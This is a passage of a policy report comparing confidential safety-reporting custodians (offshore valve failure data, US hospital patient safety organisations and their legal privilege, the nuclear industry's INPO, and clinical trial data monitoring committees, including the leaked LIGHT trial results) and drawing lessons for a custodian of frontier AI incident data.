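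An office can sometimes disclose a fault by the type of design involved. In 2022, two safety valves deep inside Gulf wells leaked fluid into the sea, and regulators and manufacturers asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) what it knew. The BTS *Special Report* (2025) sorts the valves into six designs, labelled A to F, that can cover models from different makers. It warns that hundreds of valves similar to ones whose seals failed are still in use. Operators can check their own wells against the designs without learning whose valves failed. The report came out in December 2025, about three years after the leaks. A frontier AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in that period.

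Selected researchers can also work with detailed data that the office does not publish. NSF's *SafeOCS Safety and Pollution Prevention Equipment Failure Reporting* lists the valve-failure data in a federal catalogue through which researchers can apply for access. This preserves the detail that suppression and noise remove, but a few trusted people must be allowed to see it. Under CIPSEA, they could use it only for statistics.

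AI companies already use some of these methods on their users' data. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, drops small groups, which is a form of cell suppression. This works because the company has so many users that most groups are large enough to keep. The same rule applied to six developers would discard much of what a safety researcher wanted to know.

Work on oversight by outsiders is at an earlier stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari finds them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Monitoring individual queries also directly affects users' privacy, and Ansari considers the law on this less developed than the technology.

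Noise and secret sharing also depend on companies' cooperation. They protect an honest company's data from curious readers, but neither would reveal that a developer had entered 2 when the true figure was 7. BTS found the 51 missing stack pulls by comparing named companies' reports with a second set of named records, which it could not have done with only anonymous totals.

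## Licensed private bodies hold hospitals' error reports

US hospitals can report errors to any of dozens of private bodies, known as patient safety organisations (PSOs), or to none, whereas offshore oil operators must send their failure reports to one government office. Congress created the hospital system through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Institute of Medicine had estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, and blamed most of the errors on faulty systems rather than reckless staff. Hospitals had little incentive to study such errors together, because a patient's lawyer might obtain the study and use it against them.

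Under the Act, a report or analysis that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it becomes privileged "patient safety work product". Litigants, regulators and disciplinary boards generally cannot obtain it, even with a subpoena, and the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* override any state law that says otherwise. In 2014, anyone who knowingly or recklessly disclosed identifiable work product faced a fine of up to $11,000 per violation, a much lighter penalty than the prison term for disclosing offshore reports.

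An organisation becomes a patient safety organisation (PSO) by certifying to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, that it can analyse reports and keep them confidential. It may be a consulting firm or a healthcare provider and may make a profit, but health insurers, regulators and hospital accreditors can't apply. It gets no federal funding for the work and must have contracts with at least two providers. AHRQ had 108 PSOs on its list in 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general.

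### From the ward to the national database

In January 2011 Luvetta Goff died after back surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse filed a report the same day on a web form with fields for who had been harmed, where, and how. The form belonged to the hospital's patient safety organization (PSO), the University HealthSystem Consortium, an alliance of teaching hospitals. Every 45 days the software forwarded the hospital's reports to the PSO, which could compare them with reports from its other members.

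A PSO may then send its reports to a privacy centre, which a contractor runs for AHRQ. The centre removes identifying details and sends the rest to the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which AHRQ uses to publish national figures. Goff's case could not have reached the centre at the time, because it was not ready to receive data until 2012.

| Stage | Holder | Identifying details |
|---|---|---|
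| Report from the ward | Hospital | Present |
| Analysis and comparison | PSO | Present |
| Privacy centre | AHRQ's contractor | Present on arrival, then removed |
| National database | AHRQ's contractor | Absent |
| Published figures | Public | Absent |

Neither AHRQ nor any other part of the health department can see the identifiable version of the reports. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the privilege ends once someone lawfully releases a non-identifiable version, so anyone may use the published figures, including in court.

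Identifying details therefore stay on a hospital's report much longer than on a pilot's report to NASA. Keeping them lets a patient safety organization (PSO) help a hospital investigate a particular death. But lawyers can also ask for those details, and the hospital then has to rely on judges to uphold the privilege.

### How courts narrowed the privilege

The privilege does not cover original records, such as a patient's chart, bills and discharge papers. It also does not cover information that a hospital keeps separately from its system for reporting to a PSO, even if the hospital sends the PSO a copy. The hard cases are incident reports that state law requires, because a hospital would naturally like to write one report for both the state and the PSO.

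In an early ruling in 2012, an Illinois appeals court protected Walgreens' reports of medication errors after the pharmacy chain showed that it had sent them to a PSO and kept no others. The court did not mention any state rule requiring such reports.

Kentucky did have such a rule. Goff's estate sued her surgeons and asked for the nurse's report. The surgeons argued that it was work product, since hospital staff wrote all their incident reports on the PSO's form. The Kentucky Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) because state regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports, and a hospital could not gain a federal privilege for a required record by storing it only in the PSO's system. A judge could therefore read the nurse's report in private and release whatever a state-required report would normally contain.

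Two of the six justices who heard the case dissented. They agreed that the estate was entitled to an incident report but thought it should come from the hospital's ordinary files. They argued that hospitals would be less willing to take part if judges could search the material meant for a patient safety organisation (PSO). A PSO and the American Medical Association said the decision undermined efforts to reduce patient deaths and urged the US Supreme Court to review it (Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and AMA, 2015), but the court declined.

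In May 2016 the health department issued guidance that also denied protection to records required by law. It described two ways providers appeared to be misusing the Act. Some kept a required record only in their PSO system and refused to release it. Others copied the record into that system, destroyed the original, and claimed the copy was privileged.

Later that year, the Kentucky Supreme Court took a middle course in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016). If a hospital proves that it met its state reporting duties, a judge has no reason to look at what it prepared for its PSO. Otherwise, the judge may review that material and release what the state-required report should have contained. The ruling is a stronger precedent than *Tibbs*, in which only three justices agreed on the reasoning.

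Florida's constitution gives patients a right to hospital records "relating to any adverse medical incident", including incidents that could have caused an injury but did not. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override this right. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) describes the conclusion as similar to the one in *Tibbs* and notes that the US Supreme Court again declined to intervene. But the Florida decision potentially exposes more, because the right covers near misses, which hospitals could most easily keep to themselves. One PSO told the inspectors that some Florida hospitals were not reporting safety information because they were unsure of their legal protection.

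Court rulings since then have gone both ways. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court that covers Florida held that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for something other than reporting to a PSO. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court considered two documents about the same accident. Marietta Jones had fallen on her way to a hospital bathroom and broken her hip. Staff wrote an eight-page incident report that day, and the hospital later prepared a 40-page root cause analysis, which examines why something went wrong. The court let Jones have the incident report because state rules required the hospital to track incidents. It kept the entire analysis privileged, including the passages that only stated facts.

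An AI law with the same structure would let plaintiffs obtain a developer's required incident notice but protect the developer's later study of the causes. The developer would then have good reason to put as little as possible in the notice.

### The patients' objection

Patients object that the privilege can hide negligence. Jones's illness had left her confused, so she remembered nothing of the fall, and her medical record did not say where or how it happened. The trial judge therefore ordered the hospital to release the factual parts of the analysis. The Kentucky Supreme Court found no exception in the Act for a patient who needs the facts. It pointed out that Jones could still get them by requesting other documents, sending the hospital written questions, and questioning witnesses under oath.

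That was a reasonable answer for Jones, who also got the incident report. It is weaker when the state does not require such a report or the hospital fails to write one. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* raises concerns that hospitals do not consistently follow federal and state reporting rules. A patient also has to suspect that something went wrong before she can sue. OR Manager (2025) reports that hospitals had told the affected patients about only a third of the harm events in a sample the inspector general examined.

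Patient advocates told the inspectors that hospitals may be using the privilege to avoid accountability, for example by reporting an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the patient's family. HHS OIG treats this as an allegation, although the health department had already described similar conduct in its 2016 guidance.

Abolishing the privilege might not help patients much, because a hospital that expected to hand its analysis to a plaintiff might never write the analysis down. Congress could instead require hospitals to give patients a factual account of every serious event and keep the privilege for the discussion of causes. Patients still could not obtain that discussion, which may contain the best evidence of negligence.

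### What hospitals say they gain

The best evidence on the programme's use comes from a 2018 survey of 600 general hospitals, of which 474 replied. HHS OIG estimated from it that 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable and 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent further incidents. One hospital found and fixed a malfunctioning device after its PSO warned members about it.

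Hospitals also valued "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss errors. One PSO said that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that people who hesitated to submit a report would still talk in a protected setting. A custodian of AI incident data may therefore learn about problems in meetings that people would not report in writing.

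These answers came from hospitals that had chosen to join, and the inspectors did not check them independently. Somewhat fewer of these hospitals, 63%, believed a PSO's feedback had measurably improved safety.

Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals outside the programme cited uncertainty about the legal protection of their data as a reason for staying out. But 97% said that a PSO would duplicate other safety work, and 87% mentioned the workload. A stronger privilege would not solve either problem. Hospitals may already have to report the same event to a state agency and to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and reporting it to a PSO does not excuse them from either.

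In a 2025 review, the HHS inspector general concluded that the programme "has fallen short" nationally, although it had helped some hospitals and regions. Medical care harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, but those rates don't show what would have happened without PSOs, and the inspector general found little research on the programme's overall effect. The review also cites a finding that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of harm events. Even with strong legal protection, a PSO can't learn from events that the hospital never recorded.

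### Many custodians and a thin national database

The government was slow to build the national database that was supposed to bring the data together. It completed the programme's rules in November 2008, in the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008). In 2010 AHRQ expected the database to be ready for hospital data by February 2011. But in 2017 the privacy centre had still not released any data to it, because removing identities had made the data much less useful. AHRQ opened the database's public website in June 2019, almost 14 years after Congress passed the Act.

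The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, and only three of the 44 PSOs known to work with hospitals contributed. By comparison, one PSO, run by the company Press Ganey, analysed more than 508,000 events in the year to November 2024, according to Reed's *Safety in 2025*.

AHRQ cannot require PSOs to contribute to the database, and they have little reason to volunteer. The database accepts reports only in AHRQ's standard forms, the Common Formats. About half of the PSOs that work with hospitals use these forms, and many of those have modified them or use different versions. The categories also fit some incidents badly. One PSO told the inspectors in 2018 that as many as 80% of the events it received went under "other". A PSO that does the work of converting its reports gets mostly broad trends in return.

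Some hospitals also fear that the health department, which runs Medicare, will punish them for what they submit, even though the privacy centre exists to prevent this. AHRQ has since clarified how the database protects and uses their data, and the inspector general closed its recommendation to do so in March 2026, along with one on involving patients. Two others, on coordinating with other safety programmes and on using newer technology, remain open, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*.

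Having many PSOs gives hospitals a choice. In 2023 the typical PSO worked with about 47 hospitals and the largest with 946, and some specialised in fields such as surgery or neurology. A hospital can pick a PSO whose staff understand its work, and leave if it loses confidence in them. A leak at one PSO would also expose only that PSO's members.

But splitting reports among custodians can hide a pattern. Suppose the same model of infusion pump fails at 44 hospitals, and each reports to a different PSO. Each PSO would have one report, which could easily look like a nurse's mistake, whereas a single custodian would have all 44. Large PSOs reduce this risk, but the national database was supposed to remove it. A PSO also has little leverage over a member that reports badly, because the member can switch to another PSO.

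The inspectors suggested that each PSO could keep its own records and run the same query on them, so that AHRQ would combine only the answers. This would avoid moving sensitive files, much as secret sharing does. But PSOs would still disagree about which events count as preventable harm.

England has one national service instead. The National Reporting and Learning System began collecting reports from the public health service in 2003, and a newer system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, had replaced it by mid-2024. NHS England, which also oversees hospitals, runs the service. Its staff can search reports from the whole country for a new hazard and issue an alert that hospitals must act on, which no PSO can do. No equivalent of the American privilege protects the reports, yet hospitals and other providers submit over two million a year. That suggests a privilege is not always necessary.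 However, a national scheme pays English hospitals' negligence claims, so an individual hospital probably has less to fear from a lawsuit than an American one.

Competing custodians would suit frontier AI poorly. If six developers were split evenly between two custodians, a fault that struck one developer in each group would look like an isolated case to each custodian. Each custodian would also find it harder to conceal which company had filed a report, because it would serve only three.

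## The nuclear industry's own institute holds inspection findings

US nuclear utilities share a single custodian, which they own. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying regulations was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. INPO evaluates plants but has no legal authority over them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the enforcer. It licenses reactors, can shut them down and fines their operators.

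### Ratings in a closed room

In 1991 INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against objectives more demanding than the NRC's rules. The utility must answer in writing wherever INPO sees a need for improvement, and the next evaluation team follows up on the answers.

INPO also scores each plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a scale from 1 (best) to 5 and a private meeting where INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives each company's latest scores. A chief executive might leave a technical report to the plant manager, but a bad score is harder to ignore when other chief executives see it.

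INPO tells the rest of the nuclear industry which plants are weakest and withholds their names only from the public. It therefore doesn't need the anonymity of aviation's data pool, where airlines can't see one another's results. Six AI developers would struggle to keep that kind of anonymity.

A poor score can also cost a utility money. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer sponsored by the utilities. NEIL covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing its electricity during a long shutdown. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, notes that INPO's ratings influence NEIL's premiums. The insurers that cover harm to the public did not receive the reports in 1991, according to GAO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO's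 standards still matter to insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

INPO's other main service is an exchange of event reports. In the early 1980s, US plants produced several thousand a year, which the NRC thought too many for any one utility to screen. INPO screens them and sends the important lessons to all its members, so a fault at one plant can prompt checks at all the others.

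### What the regulator may read

The NRC and INPO set out what they share in an agreement that they revise from time to time. The table follows the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), which a December 2022 agreement replaced.

| Record | NRC's access | Public's access |
|---|---|---|
| INPO's plant evaluations | May read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta | None |
| INPO's reports on events and their lessons | Receives copies for its staff | None |
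| Performance data on individual plants | Receives selected data, mostly on request | Each plant's radiation exposure and broad industry results |
| Utilities' own event reports to the NRC | Full | Full |

The NRC had a practical reason not to take copies of the evaluations. Its staff told GAO that they would have to disclose any INPO report the agency held if the Freedom of Information Act required it. This had already happened to some early evaluations. A list of released documents from the NRC (2020) includes INPO's reports on the Browns Ferry plant in 1982 and the Hatch plant in 1983.

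Under rules the NRC adopted in 1990, its inspectors at each plant had to read every INPO evaluation and record that they had done so. They could not use an evaluation as the basis for regulatory action, but if it raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the utility what it had done about the problem. They also checked that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem INPO had found, which utilities must do anyway. This arrangement therefore lets the regulator see the findings but limits how it uses them. The offshore oil regulator, by contrast, does not see identifiable details of failures in the statistical office's records.

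The 2007 agreement was not legally binding, and the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required. But the NRC expected to pursue INPO's findings itself only for significant safety problems that it had no other reasonable way to resolve.

Inspectors may not have learned much from reading the evaluations. In 1991 NRC staff described INPO's findings as very general and could not name a case in which a finding had led them to act. Yet the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Both descriptions could be accurate if INPO's teams see far more than they write down.

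### What the public misses

In February 1990 NRC staff planned to warn utilities about a type of relief valve that three plants had set incorrectly. A badly set valve could leak enough to disable the safety system it belonged to. While the staff were drafting the notice, INPO sent its members a report on the same valve, and the NRC dropped the notice. INPO's report warned the utilities, but unlike the NRC's planned notice, it was not public.

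GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years, during which the NRC issued roughly 180 notices. That is about one warning in 16. Much of the information was already public in the utilities' event reports, but readers would not have known that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. The 2007 agreement followed this recommendation only in part. It allowed the NRC to consider an INPO report when deciding whether to issue a notice, but not to use the report as the sole reason for not issuing one.

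INPO told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. A company that expected public criticism for missing an ambitious target might aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is plausible because INPO's reports focus on where a plant falls short of excellence, and a newspaper could easily present those shortfalls as dangers. The argument is much weaker for warnings like the one about the valve, which the NRC could have published without quoting any employee or naming the three plants.

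### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

Because the NRC kept copies of INPO's event reports, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government, and the dispute went to court.

Under *National Parks*, a 1974 precedent, courts asked whether disclosure was likely to make it harder for the government to get such information in future or to cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. In August 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that the government requires. It adopted a simpler rule for information supplied voluntarily, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public, as the Justice Department explained at the time.

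Under the new rule, the NRC could withhold INPO's safety reports without proving that disclosure would cause any particular harm. The reports qualified because they counted as commercial information, the NRC had not required INPO to submit them, and INPO did not customarily publish them. An earlier appeals opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* describes a large but well-defined group of recipients, whom INPO forbade to pass the reports on. The case summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that INPO compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees.

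Seven judges supported Buckley's opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. Four dissented, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who would have kept the older test for all submissions. The campaign group had warned that an agency and an industry could keep information secret by agreeing to call it voluntary, even when the agency had the power to demand it. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use all its powers to collect information. That reading of the Act is correct, but it does not resolve the group's concern. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Justice Department.

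The Supreme Court changed the test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received through the federal food stamp programme. By six votes to three, the Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent that would have required some genuine commercial harm.

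INPO's reports would probably pass even the stricter version of this test, because INPO keeps them private and the NRC has promised to protect them. The change has a larger effect on information that companies must submit. An AI developer required to send test results to a federal agency could now claim confidentiality without first showing that disclosure would help its rivals. Since 2016, however, an agency that wants to withhold a document must also foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. A campaigner seeking an AI safety report would therefore argue mostly about what harm disclosure would do. State records laws have their own tests.

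### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC received information that control-room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 31 March it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down.

INPO already knew that the plant was badly run. In Rees's account, it had pressed the company's managers for years without getting the changes it wanted. It intervened most forcefully after the shutdown, in early 1988, when its president, Zack Pate, told the company that the problems were in its senior management as well as at the plant. The company's president and chairman left that year.

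Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in INPO's closet. A utility can resist its peers for a long time, but it can't run a reactor without the regulator's permission, so INPO's advice implies that the NRC may step in next. Peach Bottom supports this view, since years of private pressure had achieved little before the NRC's order. But Pate's criticism was more specific than the order, which stopped the plant because operators were sleeping. INPO had followed the company for years and could explain to the company's board why the problem had lasted so long.

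Confidentiality had a drawback here too. People living near Peach Bottom did not know that the industry's own evaluators had been complaining about the plant. If INPO had published its concerns in 1985, the company's investors and state officials might have acted sooner. INPO would answer that the plant's staff would then have told it less.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

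The damage had developed over years, with plenty of warnings. The NRC had written to utilities in 1988 about boric acid corrosion. Photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. In 2004 the GAO found that NRC inspectors had known of deposits but not recognised how serious they were. The company later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the lid's condition. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced the agency's decision to let the reactor run until February 2002 instead of insisting on an inspection by the end of 2001.

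INPO's evaluations did not prevent the damage either. INPO later concluded that people throughout the company had shifted from pursuing high standards to justifying minimum ones, a habit INPO was founded to break. The public can't tell whether its evaluators overlooked the deposits or noticed them and failed to persuade the company to act, because the evaluations remain confidential.

Two overseers are less independent than they appear if both rely on what the plant tells them. GAO's 1991 review describes an earlier example at Davis-Besse. In 1984 an NRC team examined how the plant managed its operations and maintenance. The system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators failed soon afterwards, and the NRC switched to inspections that looked at the equipment itself. The equivalent for an AI custodian would be to read a sample of raw transcripts as well as the developer's account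 of how it monitors them.

Davis-Besse does not prove that INPO is ineffective. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had strong financial reasons to keep reactors running, so INPO's contribution is hard to isolate. There is stronger evidence that INPO spreads good practice than that it can fix a company whose managers resist.

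### Shared fate

Rees took his title from the belief that every nuclear company is hostage to the worst-run plant. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany phased out nuclear power and a hoped-for revival in the United States stalled. Utilities therefore gain from helping one another, even when doing so burdens them.

AI developers share this interest only in part. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so a fault at one could hurt many customers at once. But those customers could then switch to one of the other two, so a developer might well profit from a rival's embarrassing incident and be less eager to help prevent the next one.

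Developers do respond to one another's failures. Anthropic searched its own logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and both companies later promised to embed outside evaluators. A disaster that killed people could turn voters against the whole industry. This shared risk probably gives developers a reason to cooperate to prevent catastrophes, but a weaker reason to share data on the minor incidents and near misses that a custodian would learn most from.

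New nuclear companies don't always feel bound to the rest of the industry. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO said it was working or talking with most of the leading new companies. An AI institute would have the same difficulty with new developers, and a single reckless developer outside it could cause the accident its members feared.

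### A strong regulator

Aalo Atomics, a reactor start-up, said it needed to better understand how the NRC would oversee small reactors before committing to INPO's framework. This is a reasonable commercial position, and it suggests that companies can join a voluntary body more easily when they know what regulation will require of them.

The US has no comparable licence for frontier AI models, so an AI institute could not warn a stubborn member that it might lose permission to operate. It could expel the member, but that would do little harm unless customers or insurers cared. The threat of regulation might be enough to make developers cooperate, since utilities created INPO partly to avoid harsher rules. But Philadelphia Electric resisted its peers for years even with a powerful regulator in place, and developers facing only a possible future law would have less to fear.

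Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which would somewhat resemble NEIL. They also find that insurers have barely begun to price the risk of AI agents. The length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so an insurer's loss records would soon be out of date. INPO's ratings help NEIL because a well-run reactor usually stays well run for a while, but an AI developer's rating might mean little after it releases a new model three months later.

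A successful institute can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 Nieh justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Avoiding duplicate work makes sense if INPO's work is good, but the NRC needs its own inspectors to check that it is.

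### Little direct competition

Most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to maintain a pump. Many now sell electricity in competitive markets and have stayed in INPO, so competition alone need not destroy such a body. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a pump's maintenance record reveals little that would help a competitor win customers.

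AI developers compete on what their models can do and how they train them, and a developer's test transcripts may reveal both for its next model. INPO's members learn one another's scores by name. Frontier developers might agree to share ratings of their monitoring this way, but they would be unlikely to let a rival's engineers read their logs. An AI institute would therefore need its own technical staff to read the records and pass on only the fault and its remedy. Private meetings of rival chief executives would also raise antitrust questions, particularly if they discussed delaying a release.

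*Deep Water* proposed an institute like INPO for offshore oil, while acknowledging that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and guard their technology. It also warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry. Oil companies then set up their Center for Offshore Safety within the API. AI developers would face a similar choice between extending an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum and creating a separate custodian, as the SAFE proposal would.

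INPO gives outsiders a limited role in accrediting utilities' training programmes. A board that INPO supports decides whether to accredit a programme, and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC nominated some of the board's members, who had full voting rights but could not be NRC staff. NRC staff could attend selected meetings, but not the board's deliberations. An AI institute could let outsiders nominated in a similar way vote on when to warn the public, the decision on which its owners would have the greatest conflict of interest.

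## Clinical trial committees see results that the sponsor may not

Unlike INPO, which tells a utility exactly what is wrong with its plant, the committee that monitors a large drug trial tells the sponsor, the company paying for the trial, as little as possible. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The sponsor is not supposed to know how the two groups compare until the trial is over. But somebody needs to find out sooner if the drug is causing heart attacks, so a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

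Some clinical trials have had data monitoring committees since the early 1960s. In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health formally recommended them because people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about its early results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, published guidance for sponsors in 2006, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. A 2024 draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, would replace it, but Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes the draft as not yet in effect. Neither version is binding. FDA rules require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, though the draft strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious harm.

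### Why the sponsor should not know

Suppose that halfway through a trial of a heart drug, 60 patients on the placebo have had heart attacks, compared with 40 on the drug. A doctor who knew this might hesitate to enrol patients who could end up on the placebo. The sponsor might have a sound reason to change the trial, such as a better test for heart attacks. But if it knew these results, nobody could tell whether it had picked the change that made its drug look best. The FDA considers this bias impossible to measure or correct. It warns that an employee who knows the results could reveal them through facial expression or body language.

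### From the hospital to the recommendation

In a typical trial, the information moves as follows:

1. Doctors report what happens to each patient. A separate panel, which doesn't know who took what, may decide whether each event counts, for instance whether a patient's chest pain was really a heart attack.
2. A statistician with no part in running the trial matches the outcomes to the treatments and writes two reports. The open report gives figures for the whole trial, such as how many patients have joined or dropped out. The closed report compares the drug with the placebo.
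3. The committee discusses the open report with the sponsor, and sometimes with FDA staff.
4. The sponsor leaves, and the committee discusses the closed report with only the statistician present.
5. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation. If it sees no problem, one sentence is enough: "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." (DMC stands for data monitoring committee.) If it wants a change, it adds its reasons and the minimum data that the sponsor needs to decide.
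6. The sponsor decides whether to accept the advice. If the advice stems from serious and unexpected harm to patients, the sponsor must also investigate whether it has to report that harm to the FDA.

The statistician thus holds the comparison, the sponsor makes the decisions and the FDA enforces the rules. The committee keeps separate minutes of its closed sessions, but the secrecy is temporary because the FDA can request those minutes once the trial is over.

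The statistician may label the groups A and B in a closed report and send the key separately, in case someone mislays the report. The FDA still wants the committee to know which group is which, because the committee needs much stronger evidence to stop a trial for benefit than for harm. It may reasonably stop a trial on fairly weak evidence that a new drug is killing people.

### Members, charters and stopping rules

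A committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who know the disease, with at least one statistician and occasionally an ethicist or a patient's relative. The sponsor usually chooses and pays them, so the FDA describes their independence as a matter of degree. Under the 2006 guidance, members should have no other ongoing financial ties to the sponsor and should not enroll patients in the trial. People with strong views about the treatment are also a poor choice. The FDA's draft extends the financial rule to the sponsor's direct competitors.

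The committee works under a written charter. The draft says that every member should agree to it before anyone compares the groups, and ideally before the first patient joins. At a minimum, the charter should cover four things:

- how the sponsor chooses members and checks them for conflicts of interest
- when the committee meets, and who may attend each session
- which analyses the committee will see
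- how everyone involved will keep the results confidential.

The charter should also contain the criteria for stopping early, because a committee that looks at the data repeatedly has more chances to mistake chance variation for a real effect. By the usual 5% standard, a single test of a useless drug has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting an effect. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one such error rises to about 14%. Statisticians compensate by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. The committee can still use its judgement when the results meet the criteria for stopping, for instance if the drug works but a new side effect has appeared.

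### The LIGHT trial

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. In early trials it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA asked for a larger trial of its effect on the heart before approving it. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes that trial, called LIGHT, in which 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised cardiovascular risk took either the drug or a placebo. The researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease.

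They compared the groups with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those on the placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. To approve the drug, the FDA required the data to rule out a ratio of 2.0, a doubling of risk, after about a quarter of the expected events. It also required the data to rule out a ratio of 1.4 at the end of the trial, after 378 events.

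The design made one exception to the usual firewall by allowing a core team at the sponsor, Orexigen, to receive the first set of results so that the company could apply for approval. Everyone running the trial would remain blind. Orexigen and the FDA agreed to keep the results secret until the trial ended.

| Events | Placebo | Drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95% interval 0.39–0.90) |
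| Second quarter | 43 | 55 | — |
| First half in total | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7% interval 0.57–1.34) |

The first results ruled out a doubling of risk and seemed to show a 41% reduction. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. But Orexigen had shared the figures with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015). Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* reports that the FDA found this broke the company's data access agreement and damaged the trial so much that Orexigen would need to run another to meet the second requirement.

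On 3 March 2015 the figures became public in a patent on the drug. Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released* reports that Orexigen's shares rose 32% that day. They fell 11% that Friday, after an FDA official said the company could face penalties (BioCentury, *Orexigen falls following FDA comments*, 2015). The Medicine Maker's *Premature Revelation* quotes an FDA statement that called the early data "far too unreliable" to support any further conclusion about the drug's effect on the heart.

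In the next quarter of events, more occurred on the drug than on the placebo, which justified that caution. Steven Nissen, who chaired the trial, said nobody could be certain whether this was chance or a sign of long-term harm. The drug's early advantage looks like chance. Nissen and his colleagues explain, in a passage quoted by MDedge, that it came almost entirely from a 12-to-1 difference in deaths among patients who had already stopped taking the drug.

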